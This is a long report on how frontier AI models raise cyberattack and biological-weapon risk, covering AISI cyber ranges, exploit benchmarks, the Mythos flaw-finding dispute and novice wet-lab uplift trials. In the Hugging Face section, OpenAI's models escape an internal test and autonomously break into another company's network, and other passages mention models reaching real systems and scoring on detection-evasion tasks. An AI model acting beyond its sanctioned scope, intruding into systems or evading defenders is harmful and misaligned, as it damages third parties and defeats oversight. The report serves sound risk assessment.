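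In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

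If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would have to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the share of runs it finished. Each version of Mythos had only ten runs, so chance could also explain the difference between them.

The results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process. AISI allowed each of the leading models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving up to that limit. An older model that fails at a task may therefore still be able to do it with a higher limit.

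The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because it had no defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that the best models would soon do too well on such ranges to be told apart, and built harder ones.

#### Zero Energy

The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI left a weak route in earlier ranges for the models to find, but not in Zero Energy. It told the models to take control of the company's research systems, and they had to work out everything else.

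AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the typical time and cost:

| Model | Release | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
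| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need. Some news reports compared the run with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the range.

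AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models' methods also surprised AISI. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An attacker with an older model can use other people's tools, but these are less useful against a network where the known techniques don't work.

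Between models released about two months apart, results rose from no successes to success in every completed run, rather than levelling off. The true gap may be smaller, because AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The range also can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since neither failed, only that the newer model finished in 64% less time and at 61% lower cost.

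Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets anyone who wants fuller access to its hacking abilities.
- The network had automated protections but no security team watching it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or stay in a network once someone noticed them.
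- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. They had no passwords, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start from an existing foothold.

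These caveats are good reasons not to assume that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company. But they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since it also had its safeguards off and faced the same undefended network. Comparing models shows more about what a newer one adds than any single model's success rate does.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An expert working with GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range. If so, the newer model would add much less for experts than for novices.

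### Scores for exploiting known flaws

A cyber range tests many skills at once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, has tested exploit-writing separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared an open-weight Chinese model with three closed American ones.

CAISI tested the models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives the flawed software and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control its exploit gains. CAISI also gave the models difficult puzzles like those in hacking competitions.

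| Model | Points on ExploitBench | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

On exploits, Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. An attacker limited to open-weight models would therefore have had much less help with exploits. But Mythos Preview had no lead over GPT-5.5 on the puzzles, where the difference between their scores could be chance. How much a particular frontier model adds can depend heavily on which hacking skill the attacker needs.

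The closed models' scores also overstate how much help the public would have got from them, because CAISI switched off their external filters to measure their full ability. When CAISI tested safeguards separately on ten exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

By September the ExploitBench scores were out of date. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, although its version of the test may have differed from CAISI's. No later model can beat that score, so someone looking only at this benchmark might conclude that models had stopped improving at writing exploits.

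GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The model may also have learned about the older flaws during training, in which case its 100% score on the original benchmark overstates how well it could exploit a flaw it had never encountered.

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit 898 flaws in browsers, operating systems and other programs. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI, a research institute, that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws could give an attacker the required level of control. If OpenAI used the full set, GPT-6 Astra's score was roughly two-thirds of the highest possible score.

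### Whether small models can match Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Over 99% of the flaws were still secret because the software makers hadn't fixed them, so outsiders could check only a handful of examples. Two security companies soon argued that older models could find those too.

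#### AISLE's test

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how his company, AISLE, isolated the relevant code from some of Anthropic's published examples and asked small, cheap models whether it was secure. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's most prominent examples. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

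The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one of the eight identified the whole problem, and one labelled the code secure. Performance was also inconsistent between tasks. The model that did best on the OpenBSD flaw failed a simple exercise that a smaller model passed.

When a reader, Chase Brower, gave a small model the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then showed six models the repaired code three times each and reported false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. A model that called all code flawed would have scored perfectly on the original FreeBSD test, so the eight successes are much less impressive than they first appear.

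False alarms matter even more when nobody knows where the flaw is. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that raised false alarms at the same rate would wrongly flag more than 6,000 of the other sections. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, since the repaired section closely resembles the flawed one, but even a rate of 5% would produce 500 false alarms for someone to check.

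The other objection is that AISLE had already done the searching by selecting the code. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in an operating system, and neither amounts to a working attack. Fort accepts that his tests don't show that open models could find and exploit these flaws by themselves. He replies that a well-designed system can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so many cheap models searching everywhere may find more flaws than a single expensive model searching in a few places.

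AISLE's record supports that reply. Fort says that AISLE's system, using models from several companies, has found more than 180 flaws since mid-2025 that the software's maintainers or other outsiders confirmed. They include all 12 flaws repaired in one security release of OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. So models older than Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in important, well-studied software. But AISLE's professional staff built that system over time, so its record is much stronger evidence of what experts can do with older models than of what novices can do.

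#### Vidoc's test

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a free program that lets a model search through code. It gave each model three attempts at examples from five pieces of software:

| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption software) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
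| OpenBSD (operating system) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption software) | Partial | Partial |

This is a fairer test of searching than AISLE's, but the models still had help, because the researchers chose files that they knew contained a flaw. Vidoc's published instructions directed the models to particular lines, which made it look as if the researchers had pointed at the flaw. Vidoc said the model had divided the file into sections itself and then examined each one. Scanning one file cost up to $30, so scanning a program of 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000.

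In the wolfSSL case, one model found the code that lacked a check but misunderstood which check was missing and what the consequences were. A skilled reviewer might have worked out the rest, but a novice probably wouldn't have known the answer contained mistakes.

Vidoc's results suggest that withholding Mythos Preview did little to hinder attackers who wanted to find flaws like the FreeBSD and Botan ones. They don't show how much it hindered attackers who needed working exploits, because Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's complete attack on FreeBSD. Vidoc used closed models, whose developers could at least monitor their use. That protection was short-lived, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which had come out only about four months earlier.

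#### Weighing the evidence

Epoch AI's review largely settles the dispute by treating finding software flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, based on benchmarks that mostly test exploit-writing. GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos became clear only on harder tests. Some people had reported that the two models were equally good. Even in May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons of the two models used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both were already near the maximum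 score.

Frontier models' advantage in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Older models might have produced a similar rise with the same funding, but nobody has tested this.

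Mythos Preview seems to have added little to the search for flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

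Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal. If an expert needs an hour to check each reported flaw, 10 false alarms for each real flaw add 10 hours of work per discovery. An attacker without an expert may be unable to use a model with that many false alarms at all.

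The companies in this dispute all have a commercial interest in its outcome. AISLE and Vidoc offer systems that combine AI models with their own security software, and both concluded that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc's post ends by recommending its product. Anthropic benefits if customers and governments believe its model is uniquely powerful. The government tests therefore deserve more weight, and they support Anthropic on exploit-writing and long intrusions. They don't settle the dispute over finding flaws, because CAISI gave the models known flaws and AISI tested whole intrusions.

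### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and carried out a long intrusion against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know who was responsible and had reported the attack to the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

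Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse in order to measure what they could do.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The agent got into the system that processes datasets, gained wider permissions and moved through Hugging Face's internal network. ITPro reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and login details.

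Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The incident is therefore evidence of what the models could do outside a test, not a case of misuse. It doesn't show that a criminal could have got the same result from GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards in place. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have done it alone, since OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models.

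The Hugging Face break-in does answer a common criticism of cyber ranges, that success in a simulation may not carry over to a working company with real defences. The models that broke in included one that never solved the Zero Energy range. The unreleased model may have done the harder parts, but some real companies are also probably easier to break into than a range that experts spent months securing.

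Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, but only after the agent had reached internal data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. A human team could still stop an agent like this, but only if it noticed the attack in time.

Hugging Face was one of several such cases. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Those methods don't need a frontier model, although an older one might have been less likely to keep going once inside.

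### Signs of levelling off

Tests of short tasks show some levelling off. Irregular, the security company mentioned earlier, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on single hacking tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

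The older model scored 94% on the network tasks, so the newer one could gain at most six percentage points. On Zero Energy, however, the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. Under the simple formula for dependent steps, a model that completes each step 94% of the time would complete 30 in a row only 16% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, but it is consistent with the warning by Sinha and colleagues about benchmarks made of short tasks.

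Avoiding detection is the skill most likely to be a real bottleneck. Both models succeeded only about half the time, so the test wasn't too easy to show progress. Nobody was watching AISI's networks, so this weakness couldn't have held the models back there. Against a company with an alert security team, it might cancel out much of what the newer model gained in other areas. However, Irregular compared only two models, and the next generation may still improve. Many small organisations also have no security team to avoid.

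Well-secured targets may also still be out of reach. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. Given these findings, an even more capable model could still add to the danger.

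There is no sign that added capability has stopped helping with long intrusions and exploit-writing. AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. The benefit may be closer to levelling off for finding flaws, at least among experts with a good system for checking results. Researchers would need to test older and newer models with the same budget, on the same code that hasn't already been searched, to confirm this.

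Criminals don't seem to have made much use of these abilities yet. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Restrictions on the strongest models may have kept criminals from finding unknown flaws, or criminals may see no reason to look for them while so many victims leave known ones unrepaired. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since defenders are least likely to recognise attacks that use unknown flaws.

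## Biological weapons: advice on screen and work at the bench

An attacker can carry out a whole cyberattack on a computer. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work in a laboratory, which biologists call bench work or "wet lab" work. A chatbot can only advise on that part, and someone who knows what to do may still lack the manual skill and judgement to do it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone plans the work correctly 50% of the time with an old model and 90% of the time with a new one, and that 10% of people with a correct plan succeed in the laboratory. The new model raises the overall chance of success from 5% to 9%, and a model that planned perfectly would raise it only to 10%. Better planning can add little more because most people with a correct plan still fail in the laboratory. But if the new model's advice also helped with the laboratory work, so that 20% of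 people with a correct plan succeeded, the overall chance would be 18%. Only a laboratory trial can show whether the advice helps with that work. The trials described here used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

### Biology tasks on a computer

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of hard questions and computer tasks. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They compared work done using several frontier models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, to work done using only the internet.

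Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without it had (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of success rates was smaller, at about three and a half, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues also had scores for experts working without AI on four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

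The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The novices evidently missed some of the help the models could give. Uplift could rise without any new model as users learn to use the existing ones. A new model could also add uplift by handling poorly worded questions well, even if it were no better at biology.

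AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, where novices with it scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone in that test the key scientific paper, so the models' usual advantage may have come partly from finding the right source. But this result is less reliable than the others, because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required part. Safeguards seem to have made little difference overall, since about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them.

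### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues studied the same question in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a stock list that included things they didn't need.

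Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were off. There were five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks that together stood in for producing a virus, and an extension. Assessors judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

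| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row, the main result, is based on four people with AI and five without. Its P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

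The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its lead was clearest on the first core task, where it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who gets a long way through a task must have completed its earlier steps, so a few people with an early lead can put their group ahead at every later one.

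Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The results are consistent with AI having slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. But a gain as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on screen is unlikely, even though their novices used several of the same AI models.

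The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at the second and third core tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were two to three times as high. Nine people are too few to prove much, but this kind of dependence between steps makes the simple multiplication formula underestimate the chance of completing them all. It also means that the average novice's results are a poor guide to what the most capable novice can do.

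Participants' accounts suggest that text was often the wrong kind of help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Those who used AI most did no better on the first core task than those who used it least, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

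A novice outside the study would have a harder time than these participants, who didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. The tasks were also partly simplified. However, a determined person could spend far longer than 156 hours.

Before the results came out, a panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and both estimates were too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. In their view, then, even a very large gain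 in laboratory skill would raise the danger by a smaller proportion, which makes sense if laboratory work is only one of the obstacles.

#### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They distinguish uplift in knowledge from what they call "real uplift", a gain in what someone can do with their hands. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took three days.

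Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would still put the AI group at least this far ahead about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper describes one additional success in the group without AI, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, whereas Active Site's novices worked alone.

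The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with voice and vision kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Unlike facts about biology, equipment varies between laboratories. The later model mostly stopped making this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

#### METR's lessons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and worked on the Active Site trial, drew five lessons from it.

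The first is timing. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during this trial. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check the quick tests that developers run on each model. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result.

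Staffing the trial was a bigger obstacle than paying for it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR also warns that trials with expert teams will be harder to design, and that a trial may understate what a model can do in the real world because participants are still learning to use it. It advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

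Benchmarks are easier to repeat, but METR says that most biology tests have become too easy for models within months. A high score on those tests no longer shows whether a model would help a novice in the lab.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the Active Site result that attributes much of the novices' poor performance to the models' advice. Another common reading is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. If so, better models would add little.

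The second core task began with a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, but only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

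Better advice from a newer model can remove part of the obstacle, but a large part is physical. In the AI group, 60 people had reached the planning decision. If a model had given all of them a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who spotted the right plan in 2025 may also have been better at bench work. Even at that rate, the other 59% would still have failed.

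Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 still had room to improve at planning the work. It doesn't show that novices would succeed more often with a 2026 model, since nobody has tested novices using one. The AI group's notebooks also can't show how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes.

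#### How long the skills take to learn

Researchers disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills in person from a mentor, because much of the skill is physical and sensory. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. One success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but it doesn't show how many people have tried and failed unnoticed.

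Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, divide the skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks alone. Learning to follow a long procedure without missing anything, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that talk of a single "tacit knowledge barrier" makes the easy skills sound as difficult as the hard ones.

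The Active Site results support them on the easy skills. About four in five people passed the warm-up without being taught, and more than half of those with only the internet completed the first core task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for people without a mentor. But fewer than one in five in either group completed the second or third core task in eight weeks, so most people were held back by a lack of some skills or knowledge. Olvera's argument is stronger for those later tasks, although the reanalysis suggests that people failed partly because they lacked a correct plan.

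Automation could make the dispute less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory needs less skill at the bench, so planning ability could become the main limit again, and a more capable model would then help more. Trained people still built and supplied the laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Turner notes that the researchers didn't measure how much the laboratory would help a novice.

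### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

Trials that test only written plans or answers, with no laboratory work, began earlier. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had people plan attacks on paper, some with one of two language models and some with only the internet. Experts who read the plans found no significant difference in quality. Scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the other. The models' refusals hindered participants, so the result reflects safeguards as well as ability.

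To reduce refusals, OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, Anthropic's two 2025 trials showed larger effects, which grew with each newer model. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

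Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report on safety tests published with the model in April 2026, includes two more uplift trials. In one, people wrote out a virology procedure, and in the other they planned for a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, a summary of the card, reports an average of 5.6 critical failures (mistakes serious enough to ruin the work) with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete procedure.

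Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5 in most respects, yet people using it made one more critical mistake on average. Chance or differences between participants may explain that. If so, they could also explain much of the improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 critical mistakes, which is not much larger. The figures are consistent with a real gain from Mythos Preview but don't establish one.

These results do show that written plans still had room to improve. If critical failures occurred at random, an average of 5.6 per procedure would leave about one procedure in 270 without any, an average of 4.3 about one in 74, and an average of 2 about one in 7. Real mistakes probably cluster, with some people making many and others few, so these figures are only illustrative. But since a single critical failure can ruin a procedure, reducing the average from 4 to 2 would matter much more than reducing it from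 7 to 5.

The results from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview can't be read as one rising trend, because the studies were designed differently. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic used different tasks from one another. Some participants had doctorates in biology while others had no training, and only some of the models refused dangerous requests. One trial scored answers out of ten, another took a ratio of scores and a third counted mistakes. The internet-only groups aren't equivalent either, because a search in 2026 finds material that wasn't online in 2023. Only comparisons within one of Anthropic's series hold the task constant, and in those the numbers of participants were small or unpublished.

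The laboratory trials can't be used to compare model generations, because Los Alamos used o1 and Active Site used models from mid-2025, on different tasks and with different amounts of help. Active Site said it was committed to repeating its trial. As of early December 2026, apparently no one had published a laboratory trial of a model released that year, and the newest evidence came from benchmarks and a reanalysis of old notebooks. We therefore don't know whether uplift at the bench has risen since mid-2025, although models have improved greatly at tasks on a computer.

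### Novices or trained people

Most of this research is about novices, who critics say are the wrong people to study. Supporters of novice trials point out that there are billions of novices and comparatively few virologists, so a model that turned even a small share of novices into competent laboratory workers would greatly increase the number of people able to do harm. On that view, the Active Site result is reassuring.

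The critics reply that trained people are much closer to being able to make a weapon, so a small gain from AI could enable them to make one long before any model could do the same for a novice. In that case, a trial of novices would give a late warning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten trained people each have a 20% chance. If AI multiplies everyone's chance by 1.4, it adds 0.4 successes among the novices and 0.8 among the trained people. The conclusion depends on how many trained people would try to make a weapon, which no trial can measure.

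Trained people may also gain proportionally more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, points out that they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times the students', though this difference could be due to chance. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, people with more experience of biology gained no more from AI than the others on the first core task. But nearly everyone in that trial was a beginner, so it is weak evidence about people with years of training.

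*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics, suggests why expertise might matter. In each task, an AI agent received all the information the laboratory had at some point in the project and had to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one unless given a one-sentence hint.

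Supplying that hint takes expertise that a novice lacks. If this result holds more widely, current frontier models would help a trained person more than a beginner, and beginners would gain the most from a future model that no longer needed hints. The benchmark gave each agent only one try per task, and its criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, which may not have been the only good ones.

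AI has already improved the results of skilled laboratory staff in harmless work. In August 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reported that between 22.6% and 35.1% of AI models' designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked when tested, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical industry project. The bench work remained a separate job. For people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it, that work may not be the bottleneck, and better designs lead directly to better results.

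No published laboratory trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a newer model is most likely to matter for these people. METR points out that they are difficult to recruit, and there is no agreed standard for success in original research. A trial of experts doing genuinely dangerous work would also be dangerous itself.

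#### How Anthropic judges its own models

Developers have to decide without such trials. Anthropic divides the danger into two levels. The first is help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. The second is help with new kinds of weapon, which would require a model to replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached the first level.

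In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had not reached the second level, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. If Anthropic is right, the help from new models hadn't levelled off for those groups by mid-2026, whatever was true of novices. This is an expert opinion based partly on tests that outsiders can't see, but it is somewhat more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest in releasing the model.

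Researchers at MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 and found that the newest automated test for the second level dated from May 2026. They urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to develop new tests with outside organisations.

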